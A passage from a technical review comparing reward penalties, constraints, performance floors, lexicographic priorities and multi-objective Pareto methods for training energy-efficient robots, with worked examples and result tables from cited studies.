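Timing may also have helped ECO. Its multiplier started at zero and grew, so the robot could begin learning to walk before energy mattered much, whereas the PPO penalty applied at full strength from the start. Adding a fixed penalty late gave a similar benefit to the stair-climbing robot with wheels and propellers described earlier.

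ECO also discounted future energy use more steeply than future reward, by a factor of 0.90 per time step compared with 0.994. At 100 time steps per second, energy use a tenth of a second ahead counted about a third as much as immediate use. An energy penalty inside the PPO reward would normally share the reward's discount factor and so count energy use much further into the future, which makes it harder to work out which actions caused it.

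Two more training runs could help distinguish between these explanations. In one, PPO would use ECO's final multiplier as a fixed weight from the start. In the other, the weight would rise to the same value on a set schedule, without reference to any limit. If the second robot walked as efficiently as ECO's, the gradual start would explain the efficiency.

### Replacing reward terms with limits

*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) did much to raise interest in limits for legged robots. Designers at the time often combined ten or more reward terms, and finding weights for them could take months. Kim and colleagues kept only three terms, which rewarded the robot for following the commanded speed, using little torque and moving smoothly. They expressed everything else as eleven limits.

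Some of these limits capped how often something could happen. For example, joints could be outside their permitted torque range at most 2.5% of the time, averaged over all joints. Others capped an average, such as the speed at which feet slid along the ground. The team modified IPO so that training could start with a robot that still broke some limits. The modified version loosened each broken limit to slightly above the robot's current level, then tightened it as that level fell.

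The researchers trained seven simulated robots weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms, six with four legs and one with two. Real versions of two of the four-legged robots then walked outdoors on slopes, stairs and loose planks. In 25 minutes of sensor data from one of them, Raibo, the joints exceeded their angle limits 0.7% of the time and their speed and torque limits even less often.

To compare limits with penalties, the team took a twelve-term reward that engineers had carefully tuned for Raibo and used it to train ANYmal C, which is about twice as heavy. ANYmal C followed commands poorly and held its legs in odd positions because the sizes of the reward terms had changed with the robot and the old weights no longer balanced them. With limits, the same settings worked on both robots. This supports the argument by Ramirez and colleagues that limits transfer better than weights because limits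 are part of the specification.

On Raibo, however, the twelve-term reward did better, with a tracking error of 0.359 compared with 0.498 for limits. The gap almost disappeared when the team used the same mathematical form for the speed reward in both methods, which brought the error with limits down to 0.367. Limits therefore performed no better on a robot with already tuned weights, but they had an advantage when the robot changed and nobody retuned anything.

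Kim and colleagues also recorded how many attempts they needed to fix a simple walking controller whose body hit the ground, whose feet slipped and whose legs moved in the wrong rhythm. They needed nine attempts with penalties, where fixing one problem sometimes made another worse, and three with limits, one for each problem. But this is a single example from the designers of the limit-based method. They started each new penalty weight at 1 or 100 and ended at 1,000 and 10,000, so an engineer with a better first guess would have finished sooner.

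The study used torque as a stand-in for energy and penalized it throughout. The weight on this penalty was the only reward weight that the team changed between robots, from 0.001 for the two-legged Atlas to 0.03 for the small Mini-cheetah. The study is good evidence for using limits to protect hardware and shape a gait, but it did not test an energy limit.

Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) later applied CaT to a less stable robot in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*. The robot, Bolt, has two legs with pointed feet and no arms. The real robot walked after training with limits on torque, joint speed and the force on its feet.

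Adding more limits has been harder. When Huang and colleagues added limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance to ECO's original two, the robot's episodes became much shorter, and none of the three methods they tried met the self-collision limit. The team had set the new limits at levels the two-limit robot had already reached, so the limits could be met and the difficulty lay in training.

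Huang and colleagues suggest that humanoids have less room for error than four-legged robots because they balance on a smaller area. But Kim and colleagues had trained the humanoid Atlas with eleven limits, at least in simulation, so the algorithm probably matters too. Kim and colleagues rescaled the costs so that each had a similar influence on training, which Huang and colleagues mention as a possible remedy. The two teams also ranked the algorithms differently. Modified IPO beat P3O in the first study, while in the second, P3O kept limits that standard IPO either broke or kept only with shorter episodes.

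### A comparison with the same cost

The closest thing to a fair test comes from simulated safety tasks, where the cost counts unsafe behaviour instead of energy. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight tasks with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, and repeated every run ten times. They then chose two limits for each task and, for each limit, compared the most suitable fixed weight with PPO-Lagrangian and a PID multiplier. All three methods used the same cost.

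The table gives the return, with the cost in brackets, for two of the tasks. In one the robot moves in circles, and in the other it has to press buttons.

| Task | Limit | Best fixed weight | PPO-Lagrangian | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| Buttons | 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) |
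| Buttons | 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) |

No method was consistently best. Across the four navigation tasks and both limits, PPO-Lagrangian and the PID multiplier each had the highest return within the limit in three cases, and the fixed weight did in one. In the remaining case, all three exceeded the limit. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. The best method could also change with the limit, so a study that tests only one limit per task may favour a method by accident.

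The methods differed far more in how much training they needed. Finding the fixed weight took 250 runs per task, while an adaptive method needed ten for each limit. But the 250 runs can be reused if an operator later changes the limit. They also show how much return is lost as the limit tightens, which an operator would probably want to know before choosing one. In one navigation task, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 cut PPO-Lagrangian's return from 22.8 to 6.6.

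A fair comparison on a robot would combine this design with ECO's hardware test. The penalty and the limit would both apply to measured power, with the same task reward, discounting and amount of training. Because *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* and similar methods change penalty weights during training, the comparison should also include a penalty whose weight rises on a schedule without targeting a limit. Each method would need several training runs at several power levels. Researchers could then compare success rates at equal power, which is not possible with the underwater study's single data point per method. They would also need to report each power limit alongside the power the robot actually drew.

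A comparison of limits and penalties should count every run spent tuning either one. If the battery and mission length already determine how many watts the robot can use, the operator doesn't need to search for a limit. But an operator who wants the robot to use as little energy as possible doesn't know the right limit in advance and has to search for it, much as Huang and colleagues did.

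## Can the task be put first without choosing a weight?

An operator can train a robot to use as little energy as possible while keeping the return above a set minimum, instead of maximising the return under an energy limit. The operator then has to state how well the robot must do its job, which is often easier than stating how many watts the job should take.

For the delivery robot, a floor of 8 deliveries per mission leads to the same 50/50 random choice between Slow and Fast as a limit of 70 Wh. The multiplier now applies to the task, and at the best solution it is 15 Wh per delivery instead of 1/15 of a delivery per watt-hour. A floor therefore offers the same trade-offs as a limit and changes only which number the operator has to supply.

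### A floor on task performance

Bohez and colleagues built their 2019 method on this idea. Their agent maximises

λ · (return − floor) − cost

where λ rises while the return is below the floor and falls once it is above. An untrained agent is far below any useful floor, so λ could grow very large. The researchers therefore divided the score by 1 + λ, as PPO-Lagrangian does, and started λ at its highest permitted value. Almost all the weight is on the task at first, and it shifts towards saving effort once the agent can do the job. This order helps to avoid the trap in which a robot saves energy by never learning to move.

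The first section compared these agents with others trained on success alone. The benchmarks' own rewards are a harder test because they already include a fixed bonus for using little force. For the full episode, the table gives the average reward for success, with effort in brackets. The floor was 0.9 out of 1.

| Task | Benchmark's fixed bonus | Floor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.895 (0.73) | 0.891 (0.30) |
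| Humanoid, standing | 0.952 (27.5) | 0.961 (5.6) |
| Humanoid, walking | 0.957 (29.6) | 0.869 (21.6) |

The standing humanoid used 80% less effort at no loss, partly by placing its legs closer together. The walking humanoid averaged below its floor because it struggles for balance at the start of the episode, but it reached 0.903 over the second half. Nobody had tuned the fixed bonus for these agents, so the comparison is with a default setting rather than the best possible penalty.

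The Minitaur experiment did vary the weight. Minitaur is a small four-legged robot, simulated here on rough ground. The penalty was its motor power plus a term for legs hitting the body, and the floor on the main task was a minimum speed. For comparison, the team trained agents with fixed penalty weights and a reward that stopped growing at the target speed. The table gives the average speed in metres per second, with the penalty in watts in brackets, over four training runs.

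| Method | Target 0.1 | Target 0.3 | Target 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.003 | 0.00 (36) | 0.00 (50) | 0.00 (61) |
| Weight 0.001 | 0.09 (104) | 0.36 (155) | 0.63 (251) |
| Weight 0.0003 | 0.17 (112) | 0.46 (213) | 0.63 (333) |
| Weight 0.0001 | 0.20 (245) | 0.54 (430) | 0.76 (808) |
| Floor | 0.11 (127) | 0.34 (90) | 0.55 (143) |

The largest weight kept the robot standing still at every target. The next largest worked tolerably, but at the highest target it used 75% more power than the floor did. When the team removed the cap on the speed reward, the robot's behaviour jumped between extremes, much as the delivery robot's did. It either stood still or ran to the end of the course at about 1.25 metres per second, and none of the four weights produced a slow walk.

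The last row also shows that training did not find the least energy needed to meet the floor. The policy trained with a floor of 0.1 drew 127 watts, but the policy trained with a floor of 0.3 drew 90 and also satisfies the 0.1 floor.

A single multiplier controls only the average speed, so a robot could alternate between moving very fast and very slowly. Bohez and colleagues trained a network to output a separate multiplier λ for each state, which applies the floor to the expected future reward from every state the robot visits. With a floor of 0.5 metres per second, the robot with a single multiplier swung between too fast and too slow during training, while the robot with state-dependent multipliers stayed close to the target and used slightly less power. In some states, such as when a pole still hangs straight down, the agent cannot meet a fixed floor, so the floor would also have to vary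 by state.

The team also trained one policy that takes the desired speed as an input, so an operator could change the floor without retraining. At 0.5 metres per second, this adjustable policy used 361 watts, compared with 143 for the policy trained for that speed alone. It changed speed mainly by changing its stride length, although different speeds call for different gaits. At a requested speed of 0.6, just outside the range it had trained on, its legs began to collide and its power use rose to 774 watts.

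The method also ran on a real Sawyer robot arm, but that test did not involve energy. The arm had to bring a cube to random points in a crowded workspace while keeping it visible to a camera at least 95% of the time. Only visibility improved for about the first 200 training steps. Reaching then improved until about step 2,500, while visibility held nearly steady. The arm learned to follow the edge of an obstacle and to turn its wrist so the cube faced the camera.

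### A second policy as the standard

Bohez and colleagues could choose 0.9 because they knew that the highest reward was 1. Often nobody knows how well a robot could do, such as how fast it could run over rubble. In *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024) set the standard by training a reference policy alongside the main one for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The reference policy learns from the task reward alone, and the main policy learns to save energy while matching the reference policy on the task. The main policy's task weight rises when it falls behind on the task and drops when it gets ahead.

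Taken literally, this doesn't allow trading off any task performance. The policy must do the main task as well as the best possible policy, so for the delivery robot only Fast would qualify. Energy can still matter when many policies tie on the main task. In two of the team's tests, the robot earned the full speed reward whenever it moved at or above the commanded speed, which left a wide choice of gaits.

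The researchers compared their method with PPO at nine energy weights, including zero, using three training runs for each setting. On flat ground, their method earned more task reward than PPO did at any weight, but at low speeds it used more energy than PPO with a tuned penalty. On ground with up to 15 centimetres of roughness, it used less energy than the tuned PPO and was better at following commands above 0.4 metres per second.

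When the robot had to run as fast as it could, training with a changing weight brought it to 2.86 metres per second in simulation. PPO reached 2.12 without an energy penalty and between 1.37 and 1.64 with one. An energy term cannot raise the highest speed a robot is capable of, so task-only training must have settled on a poor gait. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the changing weight helped. If so, the result is evidence of a better search and only weak evidence about the trade-off between speed and energy. It also shows a weakness in using task-only performance as the standard, because a main policy that matched the 2.12 reference would have stopped at about three-quarters of the speed it could reach.

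The real robot reached about 2.5 metres per second and was still accelerating when the run ended, compared with 1.5 for a PPO policy trained with one of the larger penalties. The team chose that policy because the faster ones, trained without a penalty, looked unsafe in simulation. They reported speed for this test but not energy use.

The method still needs a starting weight. Mahankali and colleagues set it to 0.005 for flat ground and to 0.0002 for rough ground and for top speed. They adapted the procedure from *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), which used it for rewards that encourage exploration and had the two policies take turns collecting data. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) argue that the rule for switching between the policies is complex and adds settings. In their version,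 both policies collect data in every round, and the reference policy learns from the designer's hints instead of the task reward, because a policy trained on rare task rewards may be too weak to serve as a standard.

### Removing the conflict from each update

Peri and colleagues wanted the same ordering with only one policy. Their method, PEGrad (for "projecting energy gradients"), uses one critic to predict task reward and another to predict energy use. Each critic gives a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters improves the corresponding objective fastest. PEGrad removes the part of the energy gradient that lies along the task gradient, then adds the remainder to the task gradient.

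The justification is a first-order approximation, which treats the return as linear in the parameters near the current policy. If *g* is the task gradient and *d* is a small change to the parameters, the return changes by about *g* · *d*, the sum of the products of their matching entries. This is zero when *d* is at right angles to *g*, so such a change leaves the return roughly the same, just as walking straight across a hillside barely changes your height.

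Suppose a policy has two parameters. The task gradient is *g* = (3, 4), and the direction that saves energy fastest is *e* = (5, −10).

1. The overlap is *g* · *e* = 3 × 5 + 4 × (−10) = −25. It is negative, so saving energy in this direction would harm the task.
2. Dividing by *g* · *g* = 25 gives −1, so the part of *e* along the task gradient is −1 × (3, 4) = (−3, −4).
3. Subtracting this part leaves (5, −10) − (−3, −4) = (8, −6), which is at right angles to *g*.
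4. The remainder has length 10 and the task gradient has length 5. PEGrad never lets the energy part be longer than the task part, so it halves the remainder to (4, −3).
5. The update is (3, 4) + (4, −3) = (7, 1).

The table shows the predicted effect of moving 0.01 times each direction.

| Direction | Gain in return | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Task gradient only, (3, 4) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Simple sum of both, (8, −6) | 0 | 1.00 |
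| PEGrad, (7, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

PEGrad makes as much progress on the task as an update that ignores energy, and it also saves energy. The simple sum saves more energy but makes no progress on the task.

Peri and colleagues tested this on ten simulated tasks with a four-legged robot, a dog and a humanoid, using three training runs per task. Energy use, measured as the sum of absolute torques rather than in watt-hours, fell by 64% on average compared with ordinary training, at similar returns. On four of the six tasks with the dog and the four-legged robot, PEGrad also beat every trade-off found in the sweep of fixed weights described earlier.

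Peri and colleagues also tried a variant of an older method that removes the overlap only when the two gradients conflict. On all four humanoid tasks it earned almost no return, because the robot saved torque by falling over. But this variant also lacked the cap on length, which they suspect was the main cause. The cap may therefore matter as much as the projection, and setting it means choosing how strongly energy can influence training. They justify the cap by reporting that it worked well.

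On a real Unitree Go2 walking at a commanded 0.5 metres per second, the PEGrad policy drew 20% less current than the best tuned-penalty policy the team found. The difference was 25% on concrete and 8% on grass. When the robot stood still, PEGrad had no advantage over the tuned penalty. The walking results are encouraging but rest on limited evidence. The laboratory margins of error nearly overlap, the outdoor figures average only two trials, and outdoors the policy sometimes walked more slowly than commanded, which may have lowered the current.

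PEGrad adds about 10% to training time on one computer and nothing on another. But the Go2's training also included rewards for a natural walking style, which PEGrad did not protect as a separate objective. Peri and colleagues found these rewards hard to combine with saving energy, and suggest repeating the projection for a longer list of objectives in order of priority.

### Why many harmless steps can do harm

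Because a hillside curves, a step of any real length at right angles to the uphill direction usually changes the height a little. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that on a dome-shaped hill such a step always leads down. Suppose the return is 10 − *x*², where *x* is the distance from the best policy, and training starts at *x* = 1 with a return of 9. By Pythagoras, a sideways step of 0.1 raises *x*² from 1 to 1.01 and lowers the return by 0.01. After a hundred such steps the return is 8, although the first-order estimate of the loss was zero at each step.

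Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, give the largest step that cannot lower an objective:

2(*g* · *d*) / (*L* · |*d*|²)

Here *L* measures how sharply the slope can change and |*d*| is the length of the direction *d*. For a purely sideways direction, *g* · *d* is zero, so the largest safe step is zero. PEGrad is safer because every update also includes the task gradient. In the worked example the formula gives 1/*L*, and the cap on the energy part ensures the result is never smaller. Without the cap, the update would be (11, −2) and the largest safe step would be only 0.4/*L*.

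This protection depends on exact gradients, but a learning robot can only estimate them from a limited batch of experience. Peri and colleagues also passed their combined gradient to Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each parameter separately, so the energy part of the final step is no longer exactly at right angles to the task gradient.

Even perfect steps would guarantee only that the return does not fall, not that the policy ends up as good as one trained on the task alone. Each sideways step changes where the next task gradient is measured, which may lead to a better gait or to one that further training can't improve. On the humanoid's walking and running tasks, the policy learned faster with PEGrad than with ordinary training, so the sideways steps seem to have helped there.

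### Ranking the objectives

PEGrad approximates a strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words this way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) introduced two families of algorithms for any number of ranked objectives.

In the first family of methods, the agent learns a separate value table for each objective. In every state, it keeps the actions whose value for the top objective is within a small tolerance of the best, then chooses among them by the next objective. Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction with three routes and the tolerance is 0.2 deliveries.

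| Route | Expected deliveries | Expected energy |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 8.0 | 60 Wh |
| Lift | 7.9 | 45 Wh |
| Courtyard | 6.0 | 20 Wh |

The ramp and the lift stay in consideration, and the robot takes the lift because it uses less energy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which nobody can normally know beforehand. With a larger tolerance τ, they guarantee only that the total loss on the top objective stays below τ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.2, this bound is 20 deliveries, more than the robot makes in a mission.

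The second family of algorithms uses gradients to improve a policy. They optimise the top objective, then improve the next one while multipliers hold the first near the level it reached. This all happens in one training run, with slower learning rates for the lower objectives. These algorithms have the same guarantees as the method they build on, so if that method finds only a local optimum, they do too.

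The benchmarks put safety first and reward second, with ten runs per algorithm. In a task with a pole on a cart, the algorithm that estimates values with a neural network earned the most reward among those that learned to be fairly safe. In a grid with hazardous squares, the same algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. In a simulated traffic junction, every algorithm collided about as often as a car that acted at random, but the lexicographic ones still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but it might be unacceptable to a passenger, because an objective that training cannot improve stops restraining the ones ranked below it.

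### Thresholds, slack and agents that never arrive

Under a strict order, energy has almost no influence, because two policies rarely have exactly the same return. Designers therefore loosen the order with either a threshold or slack. A threshold is a fixed level beyond which further improvement in an objective doesn't count, such as arriving within 30 minutes. Slack is a permitted shortfall from the best achievable result, such as arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time (both examples are Tercan and Prabhu's). With a threshold of 6 deliveries, Slow, Medium and Fast all count as equal, so the robot chooses Slow, which uses the least energy. With a slack of 3 deliveries, it needs at least 7 and chooses Medium, which no penalty weight would select. If the robot may mix policies, it can use Slow on three missions out of four and Fast on the other, which also averages 7 deliveries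 and needs only 55 Wh.

The obvious algorithm applies the threshold or slack at every decision, and Tercan and Prabhu show that it can fail badly on simple problems. In one small maze, the agent's first priority is to reach a goal, and its second is to avoid bad tiles on the way. The agent earns reward for the first objective only at the goal. If later rewards count for less, every action before the last one is worth less than the threshold, so the agent takes the shortest path across the bad tiles. If later rewards count in full, every action that could still lead to the goal meets the threshold, and the agent may wander forever.

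Slack has a similar flaw. The algorithm evaluates each action as if the best behaviour would follow, and it doesn't track how much slack the agent has already used. A detour that is acceptable at one step is therefore acceptable again at the next, and the agent can keep taking detours without ever reaching the goal. In this maze, a fixed slack produces the right path only if the discount factor is below 0.62, far from the usual values near 1.

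Tercan and Prabhu's alternative uses gradients to improve the whole policy. It raises the first objective to its threshold, then works on the second with a stricter projection than PEGrad's. Each step must also slightly improve the first objective. The method found policies that succeeded at least 90% of the time in 7 of 10 training runs on one maze task and 4 of 10 on another. On a third task, with six objectives, a right-angle projection failed, and the stricter one worked only with a suitable angle, which has to be tuned.

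In each round, Qiu and colleagues' method picks a random number of objectives from the top of the priority list and trains only on those, so the agent keeps training on the high priorities. The method uses neither thresholds nor angles. Without this step of picking objectives, the agent gathered most of its experience near a low-priority goal, misjudged the gradients of the other objectives and ended with the priorities reversed. The full method completed every objective in its tests, where earlier lexicographic methods hit an obstacle or got stuck. But all the tests used a flat simulated map with one obstacle and one or two goals.

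*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also applies the approach to language models. It trains a model using several specialist models, each suited to a different objective. The method corrects each answer's most important shortcoming first, and adjusts the correction wherever it would conflict with a higher-priority specialist.

### How much energy is a trivial gain worth?

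Under a strict order that puts the task first, any gain in the task, however small, justifies using any amount of energy. A policy that makes 10.001 deliveries on 1,000 Wh beats one that makes 10 on 100 Wh. A strict order would also rank the more wasteful of Bohez and colleagues' two pole-balancing agents higher, because that agent earned very slightly more reward once the pole was up.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) trace this refusal to trade to dropping a single assumption about preferences, called continuity. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires that they consider some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. Preferences that satisfy continuity and three other standard axioms fit on a single scale. Without continuity, they may need a ranked list of scales. The paper's main concern is safety, where an outcome may be so bad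 that no benefit justifies even a tiny chance of it. Trade-offs between energy and the task are seldom like that. Most operators would accept a one-in-a-million chance of a late parcel to halve the electricity bill, so continuity holds for them and a strict order misstates what they want.

Defenders of ranked objectives can reply that a threshold or slack provides a stopping point. With a threshold of 0.9, both pole-balancing agents are good enough, so the gentler one is preferred. The operator still has to choose a number, but as with a limit, it is in units anyone can check, such as deliveries or minutes. If no policy reaches the threshold, the one that comes closest still ranks highest, whereas a constrained problem has no solution.

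A threshold works for requirements that have a level at which they are met. For other requirements, it is as abrupt as the strict order it replaces. With a threshold of 6 deliveries, the robot prefers 6 deliveries on 40 Wh to 10 on 41 Wh, and would use its whole battery to get from 5.9 to 6. That may suit an operator with a contract for six deliveries per mission, but not one who is paid per parcel.

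## What does a set of Pareto-optimal policies add?

The operator has to set weights, limits, floors and thresholds before training, often without knowing what the robot can achieve. Multi-objective reinforcement learning instead trains a range of policies with different trade-offs, and the operator picks one after seeing how each performs.

The agent receives a separate reward for each objective at every step, so a policy's return is a vector with one number per objective. If energy counts as negative, the delivery robot's Slow policy has the return (6, −40) and Fast has (10, −100). Neither is better in both entries, so ranking them during training requires information about what the operator wants.

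*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) describes two situations that call for several policies. In the first, the weights become known only after training, as when a transport system has to buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily. Training policies for all possible prices in advance lets the system select each day's policy with a simple calculation. In the second, nobody can put a number on the trade-off, perhaps because a committee disagrees about it, so people have to choose by comparing the policies themselves.

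### Which policies belong in the set?

The set needs to contain a best policy for every preference the operator might have. Roijers and colleagues call this a coverage set. Which policies it contains depends on the kind of preference and on whether the robot may mix policies.

If the operator's preference amounts to a weighted sum, Idle, Slow and Fast are enough, and they form the convex coverage set. They are also enough for other preferences if the robot may mix policies, since a mixture of Slow and Fast beats Medium. Roijers and colleagues point out that choosing a policy by coin toss can be unacceptable, for example in treating a patient. A fixed timetable can sometimes replace the coin toss, since a robot that alternates between Slow and Fast also averages 8 deliveries on 70 Wh. But if the battery holds only 70 Wh, neither helps, and the set has to include Medium.

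No weighted sum selects Medium, but other scoring rules can. The Tchebycheff rule scores each policy by its worst shortfall from an ideal result. Suppose the ideal is 10 deliveries on 10 Wh, and the operator considers a missing delivery as bad as using an extra 20 Wh.

| Policy | Shortfall in deliveries | Shortfall in energy | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Slow | 80 | 30 | 80 |
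| Medium | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Fast | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Medium wins because its worst shortfall is the smallest. However, the worst shortfall depends on totals for the whole mission. Standard algorithms cannot optimise it directly because they need a score that adds up step by step.

### The shape of the front

With mixing, the delivery robot's Pareto front is a line from Idle to Fast with one bend, at Slow. An extra watt-hour adds 1/5 of a delivery between Idle and Slow, but only 1/15 between Slow and Fast.

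An operator can trace the same line by raising an energy limit and finding the best policy each time.

| Average energy limit | Best policy | Deliveries | Gain from one more watt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Wh | Idle | 0 | 1/5 |
| 25 Wh | Half Idle, half Slow | 3 | 1/5 |
| 40 Wh | Slow | 6 | 1/15 |
| 70 Wh | Half Slow, half Fast | 8 | 1/15 |
| 100 Wh | Fast | 10 | 0 |

Setting a limit can therefore achieve any trade-off that multi-objective training can. The advantage of multi-objective training is that the operator can compare all the trade-offs before choosing one, and can see that extra energy beyond 40 Wh improves performance on the main task much less.

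*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves that fronts have this straight-edged shape in a broad class of problems with finitely many states and actions. The deterministic policies at neighbouring corners differ in a single state, and randomising between their two actions in that state produces every point on the edge between them.

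One example is a sensor that has to track accurately while limiting its transmissions. In one case, the same corner was optimal for every transmission penalty between 108.7 and 178.1, much as Slow is optimal for a range of penalty weights. If a designer trains a separate policy for each of many weights, some runs will therefore find the same policy again.

### Hypervolume and sparsity

Nobody knows the exact Pareto front for a real robot, and training produces a set of policies that approxim
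 it. Researchers usually score such a set by its hypervolume and sparsity. *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) defines both measures.

Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible results the set matches or beats, measured from a poor reference result. If the reference is 0 deliveries on 120 Wh, Slow makes 6 deliveries and saves 80 Wh, so it covers an area of 6 × 80 = 480. Fast makes 4 more deliveries but saves only 20 Wh, which adds 4 × 20 = 80. Idle adds nothing because it makes no deliveries, so the total is 560. Adding Medium, which saves 55 Wh, raises the total to 595.

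Sparsity is the average squared distance between neighbouring policies, and a lower value means a denser set. The squared distance is 6² + 30² = 936 from Idle to Slow and 4² + 60² = 3,616 from Slow to Fast, so sparsity is 2,276. Adding Medium lowers it to 932.

Sparsity depends on the choice of units. Here almost all of it comes from energy, but almost all would come from deliveries if the operator measured energy in kilowatt-hours. Hypervolume depends on the reference result, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the tasks and references match. Neither measure shows whether the set has a gap where a particular operator needs a policy.

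### Searching for the front

The simplest way to produce a set of policies is to train a separate one for each of several weightings of the objectives. Xu and colleagues compared this with their own method, PGMORL, on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with one reward for speed and another for energy efficiency. With the same amount of simulation, the separately trained policies reached a hypervolume of 5.66 million, compared with 5.77 million for PGMORL. Their sparsity was 36 times as high, so although the individual policies were good, there were wide gaps between them.

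PGMORL (for "prediction-guided multi-objective reinforcement learning") tries to spend training where it will improve the set most.

1. It trains a small group of policies with evenly spaced weights.
2. For each policy, it fits a simple curve to past training data, which predicts how much each objective would improve under each weight.
3. It selects the pairs of policy and weight that should do most for hypervolume and sparsity, and trains those policies with PPO.
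4. It stores every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives, then returns to the second step.

On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the resulting policies fell into four families with different gaits. Averaging the network parameters of neighbouring policies within a family produced usable intermediate policies, and on most tasks their results were within 1% of the target. Averaging policies from different families did not work.

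PGMORL also missed the fastest, least efficient end of the Walker2d front. A policy had to train for a long time without visible progress to reach that end, so PGMORL's predictions directed training elsewhere.

Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, replaced the predictions with a direction that improves every objective at once. They take the gradient for each objective and find the weighted average of these gradients with the shortest length. In the previous section's example, the task gradient was (3, 4) and the energy-saving gradient was (5, −10). The shortest average is

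0.75 × (3, 4) + 0.25 × (5, −10) = (3.5, 0.5)

and a small step in this direction improves both objectives by the same amount. With these numbers, it happens to point the same way as PEGrad's update. The two methods differ once a policy reaches the front, where the shortest average is zero because no direction improves both objectives. PA2D-MORL then has no shared improvement to make, while PEGrad would continue to improve the task.

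To spread the policies out, Hu and Luo divide the space of results into regions and train a good policy from each. Later in training, they find the widest gaps between neighbouring policies and train the policies on either side towards each other. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the hypervolume, in millions, over six runs of three speed-versus-energy tasks.

| Task | PA2D-MORL | PGMORL |
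|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5.74 ± 0.12 | 4.85 ± 0.56 |
| Humanoid | 51.2 ± 2.7 | 44.8 ± 5.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.79 ± 0.02 | 5.78 ± 0.02 |

PA2D-MORL was clearly better on Walker2d, and its results varied less between runs on both Walker2d and the humanoid. The two methods performed about equally well on HalfCheetah. *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported higher hypervolumes than earlier methods on seven robot-control tasks, while using much less simulated experience.

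### Building a set from finished policies

An operator may start to care about energy only after training a robot to be fast. MAPEX, the method introduced in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026), therefore starts from specialists, policies that have each trained on a single objective. It also needs the specialists' critics and stored experience.

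The method looks for a wide gap between two policies and calculates the objective weights for a policy midway between them. It then draws stored experience from the specialists in proportion to those weights. The critics estimate how good each recorded action was for each objective, and a new policy learns to imitate the actions with the best weighted score.

On a simulated hopping robot, MAPEX and an earlier method started from the same specialists. MAPEX needed about 100 new samples to reach the hypervolume that the earlier method reached with about 100,000. This is a thousandfold reduction, although the paper's abstract implies a hundred-thousandfold reduction.

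MAPEX's fronts were weaker on the speed-versus-energy tasks. When all three methods had the same total budget, including the specialists' training, MAPEX had the lowest hypervolume on both Walker2d and HalfCheetah. On Walker2d it reached 3.09 million, compared with 6.52 million for the best method. Thakar and colleagues tested only pairs of objectives, and they acknowledge that MAPEX cannot discover behaviour that is missing from the specialists' experience. This limitation may matter especially for energy, because an agent trained only to save energy can do so by standing still, so its experience may include little efficient walking.

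### One network for every trade-off

Storing a separate network for every policy becomes impractical as the set grows. A preference-conditioned policy instead uses one network that takes the desired weights on the objectives as an input, much as the adjustable policy described earlier took a target speed.

*MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network. The operator enters a weight for each objective, and the hypernetwork produces a policy for that weighting. During training, the software samples several weightings, generates a policy for each and runs the policies on thousands of simulated robots at once. A critic predicts each objective separately. The software combines these predictions using the sampled weights and updates the hypernetwork with PPO. Some samples put all the weight on one objective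 so that the policies reach the ends of the Pareto front.

The team compared this algorithm, MORLAX, with an earlier hypernetwork method, HYPER-MORL, and with AMOR, which feeds the weights into a single large policy. The table gives each method's final hypervolume in millions and, in brackets, the time it took to match the lowest of the three final scores.

| Task | MORLAX | AMOR | HYPER-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
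| Cheetah | 5.75 (144 s) | 5.74 (54 s) | 5.58 (4,955 s) |
| Walker | 6.48 (143 s) | 3.07 (1,420 s) | 5.28 (4,454 s) |
| Humanoid | 5.45 (92 s) | 3.55 (1,365 s) | 0.74 (25,050 s) |
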